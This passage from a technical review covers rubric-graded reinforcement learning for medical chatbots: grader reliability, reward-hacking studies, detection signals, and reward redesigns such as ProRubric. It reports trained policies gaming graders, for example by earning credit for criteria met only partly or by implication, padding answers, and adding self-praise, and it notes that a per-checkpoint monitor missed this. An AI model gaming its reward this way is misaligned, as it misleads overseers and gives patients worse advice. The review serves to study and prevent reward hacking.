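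Every grader in the test scored higher against the gold set than the 0.756 that one physician scored against another. The gold set is a cleaner reference than a single physician, because the group had already settled the disagreements, so the higher scores don't mean that the graders judge better than physicians. The two physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898 against the gold set, both above the best grader. But this comparison favours the physicians, because the gold set came from their own verdicts. A fair test would need physicians who had no part in creating the gold set.

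For 52 of the cases, Hisada and colleagues could also compare English-language grading with the physicians' verdicts in the original HealthBench data. The graders reached a macro F1 of about 0.67, below the 0.728 that the physicians reached with each other. The good Japanese results evidently don't guarantee equally good results with other physicians, languages and criteria.

### Two groups of Chinese physicians

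*ClinConsensus*, the Chinese benchmark with 30 criteria per case, has far more data. Zheng and colleagues had two separate groups of physicians judge answers from 11 models to 250 cases, which produced 82,500 pairs of verdicts. The first group had 90 physicians, 80 of them residents, and the second had 45, none of them residents.

Agreement between the groups depended on which model had written the answers. Macro F1 was 0.837 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.706 for Kimi K2.5, with an average of 0.772. In one of the cases with the lowest agreement (macro F1 of 0.253), a patient with diabetes reported chest tightness and near-fainting. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a plausible overview that included the warning signs, but it left several instructions general or implied. The criteria required specifics, such as when to call for emergency help and a warning against changing medication without advice. The physicians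 disagreed on whether implied advice was enough.

This dependence on the answering model is a good reason to test graders on the policy's own answers. A grader that physicians find reliable on DeepSeek's explicit answers could be much less reliable if the policy's answers only imply their points.

Zheng and colleagues also compared three graders with both groups.

| Grader | Macro F1, first group | Macro F1, second group |
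|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.779 | 0.738 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| Qwen3-8B trained on physicians' verdicts | 0.844 | 0.808 |

As a grader, an open model with eight billion parameters did at least as well as GPT-5.1, and training it on about 52,000 physician verdicts improved it further. Those verdicts were on answers from 12 other models. But the paper doesn't describe keeping the training and test cases separate, so the trained grader had probably already seen the test questions and criteria, paired with different answers. Its advantage might be smaller on new cases.

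GPT-5.1's main fault was strictness. It marked 36.9 per cent of criteria as met, compared with 51.0 and 54.3 per cent for the two physician groups. Zheng and colleagues still chose it as their main grader, partly because they wanted conservative scores and partly because it hadn't been trained on their physicians' verdicts. That choice is reasonable for a benchmark, but in training, a strict grader can fail every answer in a group on a criterion that some of them meet, and that criterion then has no effect on the update.

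### When criteria leave less to interpret

Agreement can be much higher than in these studies. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) linked each criterion that makes a medical claim to the exact passage in the guideline or other source that supports it. Each criterion also checks only one thing. On 1,296 verdicts about answers to laboratory-report questions, the automatic grader reached a macro F1 of 0.930 and a kappa of 0.861 against the majority verdict of three physicians. The physicians averaged 0.904 when each was compared with the other two.

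The grader's macro F1 varied with the task. It was 0.968 for calculations, such as working out a liver fibrosis score from blood values, and 0.848 for applying evidence to the individual patient. The physicians also agreed least on applying evidence, at 0.801. This pattern suggests that judgment calls limit agreement more than the grader's ability does.

These figures aren't directly comparable with HealthBench's. A majority of three physicians is a steadier reference than one physician, all the answers came from a single model, and laboratory reports leave less room for interpretation than a parent's message. The study also didn't test the same criteria without linked sources, so it can't show how much the links helped.

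### How random errors average out

No grader in these tests was free of errors, but the harm they do in training depends on whether they are random. Suppose a grader gets each verdict wrong with probability $e$, independently of all its other verdicts. A single verdict then has a variance of $e(1-e)$. With $p_j$ for the points and $Z$ for the sum of the positive ones, the standard deviation of a HealthBench-style reward is

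$$\text{sd}(r)=\sqrt{e(1-e)}\;\frac{\sqrt{\sum_j p_j^2}}{Z}$$

With $M$ criteria of equal positive value, this simplifies to

$$\text{sd}(r)=\sqrt{\frac{e(1-e)}{M}}$$

At an error rate of 10 per cent, the first factor is 0.3, so the reward has a standard deviation of 0.3/√10 = 0.095 with 10 criteria and 0.3/√25 = 0.06 with 25. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) derives the same averaging effect for scientific questions and uses it to argue for grading criteria separately instead of asking for one overall rating.

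Unequal points weaken the effect. The fever rubric has seven criteria, but the two worth 8 and −8 points contribute 128 of the 187 in the sum of squared points. The standard deviation of the score is 0.3 × √187/25 = 0.16, about what three equal criteria would give. This is four times the difference between the short and long replies' scores, so a single round of grading with this error rate would rank the two replies incorrectly almost as often as correctly.

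Training can still work with such a reward. Random errors shrink the expected gap between any two answers' scores by the same factor, $1-2e$ (0.8 here), so they don't change which answer scores higher on average. Over thousands of answers, the errors push the policy in different directions and largely cancel, while the consistent difference remains. Such noise mainly slows training.

### Why shared leniency doesn't

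The calculation depends on the errors being independent. A grader that is impressed by one confident answer may be too generous on many of its criteria at once. If the errors on any two criteria have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard deviation for $M$ equal criteria becomes

$$\text{sd}(r)=\sqrt{e(1-e)\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{M}\right)}$$

Only the second term in the bracket shrinks as the rubric grows. With an error rate of 10 per cent, even a modest correlation removes most of the benefit of a long rubric.

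| Equal criteria | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.095 | 0.159 |
| 25 | 0.060 | 0.144 |
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.137 |

Correlated errors can still cancel over many answers if they are as often too generous as too strict, but not if the grader is consistently more lenient toward answers with some feature, such as length. Suppose a short reply and a long reply each meet half of their criteria. The grader judges the short one correctly but passes one in five of the long one's failed criteria because the reply sounds thorough. On average, the short reply scores 0.50 and the long one scores 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.60. Adding more criteria reduces the random noise in the scores but leaves this gap of 0.10 unchanged, which makes the false advantage easier for GRPO to reinforce.

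If the grader were equally lenient towards both replies, each would receive 0.60 and neither would gain an advantage. A grader's overall strictness is therefore a smaller problem for GRPO than strictness that varies between answers. *MedPsy* (2026), a paper on small medical models, compared three graders that differed mostly in overall strictness. CompassJudger-2-32B gave the highest HealthBench scores, followed by Llama-3.3-70B and then GPT-OSS-120B, the grader from the heart study, but all three ranked the paper's finished models in the same order.

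In *ClinConsensus*, the difference between graders was less uniform. GPT-5.1 passed fewer criteria than the physician-trained grader for each of the 11 models, but the graders ranked the models differently and agreed on only two of the top three. At least one grader must have been stricter with some models' answers than with others'.

An average error, like those in the Japanese comparison, can't reveal this. A grader could be 0.10 too generous with long replies and 0.10 too strict with short ones, and its average error would be zero if the test contained equal numbers of both. Developers need to calculate the error separately for long and short answers, and for explicit and implied advice. For criteria with negative points, a wrong "not met" makes the reward too high.

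Developers should check the grader again during training, against new physician verdicts on the policy's latest answers. A grader may be accurate on the policy's early answers but too generous with a style that is still rare in them. If that style earns a higher reward, GRPO will make it common.

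## How a trained model games the grader and the rubric

A model in training can raise its reward without giving better answers, which researchers call reward hacking or gaming. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tracked this through whole training runs at Scale AI. A model can game the grader by writing answers that get credit for criteria they don't meet. It can also game the rubric by meeting the criteria while its answers get worse in ways the rubric doesn't cover.

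Mahmoud and colleagues told these apart by using one grader for the reward and a panel of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, to check it. Every 25 training steps, the training grader and the panel graded the policy's answers to the same 300 test prompts. The panel's grades had no effect on training. Because both used the same answers, criteria and points, any difference between their scores comes from the graders.

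The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for five passes over 12,519 medical prompts, sampling 16 answers per prompt. Parallel runs used 19,806 science prompts. The training rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection written by language models, so the study used physician-written criteria only when testing the models on HealthBench.

### Choosing a weak and a strong grader

Mahmoud and colleagues first had candidate graders judge the untrained policy's answers to 1,000 medical prompts, and compared the verdicts with the panel's majority.

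| Grader | Agreement with panel | Wrongly "met" | Wrongly "not met" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% |

Each row adds up to 100, so the error columns are shares of all verdicts and understate how often a grader passes an unmet criterion. On a separate sample of prompts, the panel gave the untrained policy about 29 per cent of the available points. If that means roughly 70 in every 100 criteria were unmet, GPT-4o-mini passed about one in seven of those, GPT-OSS-120B about one in fifteen, and Qwen3-30B-A3B more than half.

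The researchers trained two policies with identical settings except for the grader. One used GPT-4o-mini, the cheap model that also graded the main runs in *Rubrics as Rewards*, and the other used GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run.

They also compared the graders with medical experts on about 3,200 verdicts. GPT-4o-mini reached a macro F1 of 76.3 and GPT-OSS-120B 80.2, a small gap given how differently the two training runs went. The experts judged answers from older GPT-4 models, which had not been trained against either grader. The panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, about the same as GPT-OSS-120B, so the panel isn't necessarily right when it disagrees with GPT-OSS-120B.

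### How much of the new credit is false

As training goes on, the grader credits the policy with more and more criteria. Some of this credit reflects better answers and some reflects gaming. The exploitation rate estimates the false share of the new credit:

$$E=\frac{\sum_j p_j\,n_j\,u_j}{\sum_j p_j\,n_j}$$

The sums run over every criterion of every test prompt, and $p_j$ is the criterion's point value. The indicator $n_j$ is 1 if the grader credits the criterion now but didn't at the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. The indicator $u_j$ is 1 if all three panel models reject it.

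Suppose that at one checkpoint the policy's reply about the feverish baby gets credit only for recommending emergency assessment. At the next, the grader also credits it with asking about feeding and alertness (4 points), explaining how to measure temperature (3) and advising on fluids (3). All three panel models reject the credit for feeding and alertness. Two also reject the credit for fluids, but the third accepts it, so it doesn't count as false. The exploitation rate is 4/10, or 40 per cent. The calculation excludes the points for emergency assessment because they aren't new.

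With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the share of newly credited points that no panel model would have awarded rose from 39 to 65 per cent on medical prompts. With GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger grader, the rate stayed between 15 and 21 per cent and showed no upward trend. The science runs had higher rates but the same contrast, with 63 rising to 75 per cent for the weaker grader and 19 to 28 per cent for the stronger one. When the researchers repeated the medical run with the weaker grader and larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again began near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 points.

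The exploitation rate describes only new credit. Once a policy runs out of real improvements, the false share of its new credit can rise even if it gains false credit no faster than before. The scores over time show whether the answers stopped improving. In the table, the panel reward counts a criterion as met only if all three panel models accept it. GPT-4.1 graded the HealthBench answers on 1,000 conversations.

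| Training step | Panel reward, weak grader | HealthBench, weak grader | HealthBench, strong grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.246 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.332 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.365 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 250 | 0.379 | 0.291 | 0.307 |
| 350 | 0.379 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.360 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

With the weak grader, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain. (The paper reports a quarter, but its scores give 19 per cent.) GPT-4o-mini's reward kept rising until the end of training or very close to it, so a developer watching only that number would have had no reason to stop. The final policy still scored well above the untrained one, so training with the weak grader produced a net improvement despite the gaming.

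### Three kinds of false credit

For each of the 53,447 false credits in the medical and science runs, GPT-5.4 compared the training grader's explanation with the panel's and wrote one sentence on what went wrong. A smaller model then sorted these sentences into categories. The shares below are for all the runs combined, and the examples are invented.

| Kind of false credit | Share | Criterion | What the reply says |
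|---|---|---|---|
| Only partly met | 36.0% | Advises on fluids and says when to seek help again | "Offer small feeds often." |
| Implied but not stated | 34.6% | Says the infant needs emergency assessment today | "Doctors take fever in young babies very seriously." |
| Matched too loosely | 29.4% | Explains how to measure temperature | "Keep an eye on her temperature." |

In nearly all the partly met cases, the criterion joined two requirements and the answer met only one. The grading prompt already included an instruction to reject an answer if any part was missing, so repeating it is unlikely to help much.

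The panel may be stricter about implied content than physicians would be. The physicians in *ClinConsensus* disagreed about whether implied advice was enough, so some of these credits are false only on a literal reading. The credit for the reply in the table is false even on a looser reading, because a worried parent could read the reply and still wait until morning.

The weak grader gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the three kinds of false credit appeared in nearly the same proportions with both. These proportions also hardly changed during training. As the policy improved, it produced more answers with the same few faults rather than developing new ones. A developer can therefore look for these faults in an early checkpoint and expect to find them again in later ones.

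### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Checking every verdict with three frontier models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which requires no grader. At each checkpoint, the policy receives a test prompt with the rubric included and writes ten answers. The researchers then calculate how probable each answer is for the same policy with the rubric in the prompt and without it:

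$$\Delta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\ell_{\text{without}}(y_i)-\ell_{\text{with}}(y_i)\right]$$

Here $\ell(y_i)$ is the average log-probability per token of answer $y_i$, and $N$ is 3,000 (ten answers to each of 300 prompts). Suppose an answer has an average log-probability of −0.5 with the rubric and −0.8 without it. The gap is −0.3, so a typical token is 0.74 times as probable without the rubric. As the gap approaches zero, the policy becomes as likely to write the same answer without seeing the rubric as with it.

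The comparison makes sense only if answers written with the rubric scored well with the panel, and they did. Even the untrained model earned a panel reward of 0.75 when given the criteria, compared with 0.25 without them. In the weak-grader run, the model's score without the rubric never rose above 0.38 during training. The model could already write answers that met most criteria when given the rubric, and training had to teach it to do so without it.

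Within each run, the gap closely followed the panel reward, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. In the medical run with the weak grader, both peaked at step 250. Across the three policy sizes, stopping when the gap was smallest would have given up at most 0.13 percentage points of panel reward, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 for stopping at the highest training reward. The improvement is modest, but measuring the gap costs far less than using a panel.

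The method needs the rubric and access to the policy's token probabilities. It can't detect a faulty rubric, because it measures how closely the policy's answers resemble answers written to satisfy that rubric.

### A strong grader and a worse answer

The run with GPT-OSS-120B had little false credit and a rising HealthBench score. To see whether its answers were also better overall, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare the trained policy's answers with the untrained model's on 500 medical prompts. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when they didn't. The paper's table of counts covers only the 432 prompts without ties, and gives 86.3 and 82.2 per cent. On 304 of these prompts, the judges switched from the trained policy's answer to the untrained model's when the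 rubric was absent.

The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities, both on these prompts and on HealthBench.

| Quality | Medical prompts, untrained | Medical prompts, trained | HealthBench, untrained | HealthBench, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
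| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

Completeness rose while factual correctness, conciseness and relevance fell. The average answer to the medical prompts grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the loss in overall quality was more than twice as large on medical prompts and about five times as large on science prompts as with the strong grader. But even with the strong grader, the judges without the rubric rated the trained models below the models they started from.

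The decline was much smaller on HealthBench, where judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model on 57 per cent of untied prompts. The HealthBench score rose from 0.21 to 0.31 during the same run. That score can reveal a policy gaming a weak grader, as it did after step 200, but because it also comes from a rubric, it can rise even while other readers like the answers less.

The judges without a rubric weren't entirely neutral. They had instructions to rate conciseness and relevance, count false claims, and score a long answer with several errors below a short accurate one. These instructions describe the trained model's faults fairly closely, so a judge with vaguer instructions might have preferred the untrained model less often. The study didn't have physicians choose between the two sets of answers.

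### Why adding more earns more

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics give too much weight to including things. A language model sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 of the medical prompts by what the grader had to check. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting feature, carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, and criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6 per cent. HealthBench is more balanced, at 76.1 and 22.5 per cent, partly because physicians gave many of its criteria negative points.

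A physician can list the facts that a good answer about a baby's fever should contain, but not every false or distracting sentence that a model might add. The model can therefore gain points by adding material and will rarely lose any for adding too much. During training, the share of inclusion points earned rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share for avoiding faults fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. Safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, can be added to almost any medical answer, and the share of points earned for them rose the most, from 25.6 to 60.4 per cent.

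The link with factual errors is less direct. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt from different points in training. Answers that met more inclusion criteria were longer (a correlation of 0.53) and contained more wrong claims (0.20), but the proportion of claims that were wrong was unrelated to the number of criteria met (−0.01). This suggests that the policy made more errors because it made more claims. The judges' scale for factual correctness depends on the number of errors, with the lowest rating for five or more false claims, so a longer answer with the same error rate would score lower. The number of errors also matters to patients, since one wrong dose can cause harm no matter how many correct sentences surround it. On HealthBench, the correlation with the number of wrong claims was only 0.07.

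All this evidence is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a policy on a more balanced rubric to see whether the decline disappeared, and the way the reward adds up the criteria could also have caused it. They ran each configuration only once, so their error estimates cover the choice of test prompts but not how much the results would vary if they repeated the training.

### Errors that no criterion anticipates

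A wrong claim doesn't lower the score if no criterion covers it, as with the ibuprofen advice in the fever example. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by adding errors to medical answers. OpenAI's o3 answered 500 HealthBench conversations, and a second model inserted errors of 13 types, such as a wrong dose, a missed contraindication or a fabricated study, into copies of the answers. Each copy had one error, and an answer could have several copies, one per type of error. GPT-4.1 then graded the original and each copy with the same HealthBench rubric.

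In one pair about a child's ear infection, the original suggests a painkiller "like acetaminophen or ibuprofen". The copy suggests one "like aspirin", which can give children Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous illness.

The researchers summarized 1,921 HealthBench pairs with the paired AUROC, the share of pairs in which the original scores higher than the damaged copy plus half the share of ties. A perfect rubric would score 1, and one that ignored the errors would score 0.5. HealthBench scored 0.599, which means the original won only about 20 percentage points more often than the damaged copy. Ties were the most common outcome. HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per prompt instead of eleven, was close to chance.

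Twelve reviewers, including five doctors and four medical students, assessed 117 pairs, two reviewers to a pair. In 80 per cent of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. They were unanimous that wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds, such as a blood-pressure target, would do so, yet these were among the errors the rubrics missed most often. The rubrics did better at catching advice to wait when a patient needs care, probably because physicians think of that danger when they write the criteria. Two other graders also gave both answers in a pair the same score more often than they favoured either one, so a better grader alone won't solve the problem. With the haemophilia rubric, for instance, a grader could catch a wrong dose of clotting factor, but not a wrong dose of a painkiller that the answer mentions in passing.

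Farrow and colleagues tested only scoring, so they don't show that a policy would learn to make such errors during training. They also didn't verify that o3's original answers were free of errors. Still, their result helps explain how factual correctness could fall in the strong-grader run without lowering the reward.

### Planting a bias to see when gaming begins

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows which of the grader's biases the policy is exploiting or when it began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by adding a known bias to the grader. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B graded each answer with the rubric, and another checked for a specific habit, which raised the reward by 0.5 if present. They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench with one habit at a time.

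They dated the start of gaming to the point where the biased reward had diverged from the rubric score and the habit had become common among the highest-scoring answers. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench.

| Habit that earned a bonus | Start of gaming | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 |
| Polite or reassuring closing | Step 68 | 43.2 |
| "Feel free to" closing | Step 91 | 44.4 |
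| Praising its own answer | Step 460 | 36.1 |

A fourth habit, using a fixed layout, never became established on HealthBench. Self-praise appeared last but did the most damage, leaving the policy worse than before training. A run that seems free of gaming after 300 steps can evidently still go wrong.

When a habit appears seems to depend on whether good answers already contain it. During the first 60 steps, the odds of a polite or reassuring closing were about the same in good and poor answers, but the odds of self-praise in a good answer were 0.57 times those in a poor one. A habit that often accompanies good answers appears earlier because GRPO reinforces it along with them. Across six runs, three of them on a general instruction-following dataset, habits with lower odds ratios tended to appear later.

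Wang and colleagues also tested whether a model could tell when gaming began from the training logs, which contained the prompts, rubrics, answers and rewards but not the separate rubric score. They built an agent that could compare checkpoints, count phrases and run its own calculations. It placed the start at steps 75, 86 and 454 in the three HealthBench runs, each within seven steps of the reference. This cost about five cents per run.

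A simpler monitor examined 16 checkpoints separately, reading three answers from each along with the model's reasoning. It raised no alarm in any of the three HealthBench runs, even when it also had the rewards. The evidence of gaming is that a phrase, such as a friendly closing, goes from rare at step 50 to appearing in most of the best-scoring answers by step 150. A monitor that examines each checkpoint separately can't detect that change, and a single friendly closing is no reason for suspicion.

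The planted biases were probably easier to find than natural ones, because each run had a single bias with a large bonus. The comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a run without gaming, because all six runs contained it.

### Warning signs during a run

A developer can check for most of these signs at regular intervals, using a fixed set of prompts that training never touches.

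- The training reward keeps rising, but a stronger grader's score for the same answers levels off or falls.
- The exploitation rate climbs from one checkpoint to the next. The trend matters more than the level, since some disagreement between graders is normal.
- The self-internalization gap stops closing or begins to widen.
- Answers keep getting longer, and the policy earns more points for including things but no more for avoiding errors.
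- The same closing, disclaimer or self-assessment spreads among the highest-scoring answers. It's best to count it at several checkpoints. In one trial, a detection agent compared little more than the first and last checkpoints and dated the start of gaming to step 631 instead of step 116.
- Physicians or judge models that haven't seen the rubric begin to prefer answers from an earlier checkpoint.
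- An answer keeps its full reward after someone changes a dose in it to a dangerous one. A developer can run this test before training begins.

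## Changing the reward to stop the gaming

A developer who sees these warning signs can stop the run early or change the reward so that gaming raises the score less. In the fever case, a better reward would rank the short reply, which currently scores 0.48, above the long one, which scores 0.52 because points from other criteria make up for its missing referral. Researchers call this compensation, and every weighted sum allows it because a point counts the same whichever criterion it comes from.

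### Groups that count only as a whole

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a reward called ProRubric, which limits compensation. It sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the steps of a consultation. An answer earns a group's points only if it satisfies every criterion in the group. For a criterion with negative points, this means avoiding the fault. If $q_i$ is 1 when the answer satisfies criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, the reward is

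$$r=\frac{\sum_k W_k\prod_{i\in I_k}q_i}{\sum_k W_k},\qquad W_k=\sum_{i\in I_k}|p_i|$$

where $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$ and $W_k$ is the group's weight. The fever rubric could be split into three groups, with "disposition" as the clinical word for where the patient should go next.

| Group | Criteria | Points | Short reply | Long reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition | Emergency assessment today (8), said in the opening lines (4), no advice to wait at home (8) | 20 | 20 | 0 |
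| Assessment | Feeding and alertness (4), measuring temperature (3) | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Home care | Fluids (3), when to seek help again (3) | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Score | | 33 | 0.61 | 0.39 |

The short reply now wins clearly because the extra 8 points for not advising a wait depend on the referral. In a plain sum over the same 33 points, both replies would earn those 8 points and the long one would still lead by 21 to 20.

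Grouping also means that the policy gains most by finishing a group that is nearly complete. In a plain sum, explaining how to measure temperature earns 3 points whatever else the answer contains. In the assessment group, it earns 7 points if the answer also asks about feeding and alertness, and nothing otherwise. The explanation is therefore worth an average of 1.4 points for a policy that asks about both 20 per cent of the time, and 6.3 points for one that does so 90 per cent of the time.

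Before training, a language model rewrites each group of criteria as a short paragraph, and the grader gives one verdict per paragraph instead of judging each criterion separately. Each paragraph ends with a failure clause, which names a fault, such as delaying urgent care, that fails the whole group no matter what else the answer contains. A failure clause can cover faults that no original criterion mentions.

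Points from one group of criteria can still make up for points lost in another. In the paper's example, a user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, and the rewriting model sorts 32 criteria into four groups. The group on recognising the emergency is worth 59 of the 233 points, and the group on possible causes is worth 118. An answer that fails the emergency group can therefore still score 0.75. A physician who thinks this is wrong would have to set the group weights directly instead of adding up the original points.

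### What grouping recovered

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B for 300 GRPO steps on medical prompts from RubricHub, with three random seeds per method. Doubao-mini, a ByteDance model, graded the answers during training. After training, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored each policy on HealthBench in two ways. Coverage is the score on the case-specific criteria. The paper calls the score on the consensus criteria "appropriateness". These criteria, such as whether an emergency referral is clear, were not used in training.

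| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, new point values | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

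Training on the weighted sum raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half. In a repeat of the run, appropriateness on a sample of 300 prompts fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps.

In one test prompt, which is close to the invented case, the user writes only "My baby has a fever." The policy trained on the weighted sum replied with 10,890 characters and failed both consensus criteria that apply. One is that the referral shouldn't be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care. The ProRubric policy replied with 5,277 characters and met both criteria.

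Shorter answers barely helped. Tripling the points for critical criteria and giving none to formatting and duplicates also made little difference. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 points, about a third of the loss. The rewritten paragraphs and failure clauses added another 1.9 points, less than the variation between seeds.

Without any regrouping, implicit aggregation (the row with one overall rating) did as well as ProRubric, and slightly better with Qwen3-8B, at 47.6 against 45.8. Gunjal and colleagues had also found that their implicit reward beat their explicit one. A developer who doesn't need a verdict on every criterion could ask for an overall rating instead.

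### Still below the untrained model

DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored every policy trained by reinforcement learning lower on appropriateness than the model it started from. The researchers also tried penalizing drift from the starting model, which they had not done in the runs above. The table gives coverage first and appropriateness second.

| Strength of penalty | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
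| 0 | 32.1 / 26.0 | 35.0 / 36.8 |
| 0.005 | 28.8 / 25.8 | 30.2 / 36.9 |
| 0.01 | 27.7 / 27.9 | 30.5 / 48.0 |
| 0.04 | 28.4 / 49.3 | 28.4 / 53.6 |

With the strongest penalty, ProRubric came within half a point of the untrained model's appropriateness score of 54.1, but mostly because training had hardly changed the policy. Its answers averaged 3,300 characters, compared with 3,000 before training. The paper concludes that a penalty restores appropriateness only once learning stops. That fits the weighted sum well, but not ProRubric with a penalty of 0.01, which kept nearly half of the coverage gain and lost only 6.1 points of appropriateness. This looks like the best compromise in the table.

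Fine-tuning without reinforcement learning did far better, reaching 66.3 on appropriateness with about the same coverage as ProRubric. The model learned to imitate answers that had each scored best out of six on the same kind of rubric. A rubric can evidently be safe for choosing among six answers and still fail under 300 rounds of optimisation. Part of the advantage may also come from the answers, which could be better than anything a four-billion-parameter model would write. In Gunjal and colleagues' comparison, fine-tuning on expert answers came last, so the choice of answers clearly matters. Fine-tuning also lowered scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions outside medicine, by 5.1 points for the 4B model and 12.0 for the 8B model, while training on the weighted sum raised the scores of both.

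ProRubric didn't do better partly because, like the weighted sum, it barely penalised answers for leaving out their most important advice. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 prompts and measured how each edit changed the reward on a 100-point scale. Mentioning a relevant item without analysing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points but ProRubric by only 2.2. Recommending a needless high-risk test lowered ProRubric by 5.8 points and didn't change the weighted sum. But deleting the answer's key recommendation lowered the weighted sum by only 0.9 points and ProRubric by 2.2. For comparison, a harmless paraphrase moved either reward by about a point.

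The measured fall in appropriateness depends on the judge. Under the weighted sum, it was 28.1 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge but 8.2 with Doubao-lite, a relative of the training grader. Doubao-lite also rated one variant of ProRubric with partial credit slightly above the untrained model. GPT-5.6-luna scored the untrained model 33.7, the weighted sum 14.4, ProRubric 20.3 and verbatim grouping 22.4. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's macro F1 against the HealthBench physicians was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. With all three judges, the weighted sum lowered appropriateness and grouping reduced the loss, but the exact size of these effects is less certain.

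### Missing penalties or the wrong sum?

Mahmoud and colleagues attributed a similar decline to missing penalties, since most of the rubric points reward including things and few penalise errors or padding. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the decline to the weighted sum. If missing penalties are the cause, adding them to the existing sum should help, and regrouping the old criteria shouldn't. If the sum is the cause, regrouping should help, and a policy should be able to offset any new penalty with points from other criteria.

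Regrouping helped, which suggests that missing penalties are not the whole explanation. Adding a penalty to the sum also helped. The researchers added one criterion to every rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the user. Appropriateness under the weighted sum rose from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly matching verbatim grouping, with no loss of coverage. Adding the same criterion to ProRubric raised appropriateness from 36.8 to 43.1. The gains largely add up, which suggests two separate faults. However, the new criterion covers nearly the same things that the consensus criteria test, so this comparison overstates its benefit.

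Adding penalties helped much less in a second set of experiments. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same medical prompts that Mahmoud and colleagues used. GPT-5.4, without seeing a rubric, then compared each policy's answers with the untrained model's. It preferred the policy trained with the standard weighted sum on only 3.1 per cent of medical test prompts. Adding two criteria, one against unnecessary content and one against factual errors, raised this win rate to 4.3 per cent. Giving more weight to existing criteria about faults raised it to 8.5 per cent. On HealthBench, the extra criteria raised the win rate from 7.1 to 18.5 per cent, while the heavier weights lowered it to 6.3 per cent.

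The weight of the new criteria may explain why the two studies got different results. In the ProRubric experiment, the added criterion was worth at least a fifth as many points as all the others combined. Rubrics in this collection have roughly 30 criteria, so a model could easily make up the points lost on two more of ordinary weight by meeting others, as the compensation argument predicts.

Grouping does not discourage unrequested advice that is correct and relevant. Answers from the model trained with ProRubric still averaged 9,800 characters. When the researchers added a large block of such advice to the untrained model's answers on 35 medical prompts, the weighted-sum score rose by 41 points and the ProRubric score by 49. Grouping makes an omission harder to offset, but a reward also needs to penalize excess.

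### A charge for unnecessary sentences

Ryu and colleagues build a reward called FORK that penalizes unnecessary or incorrect sentences. They treat the usual rubric score as recall, the share of the wanted content that the answer contains, and add precision, the share of the answer's sentences that are both necessary and correct.

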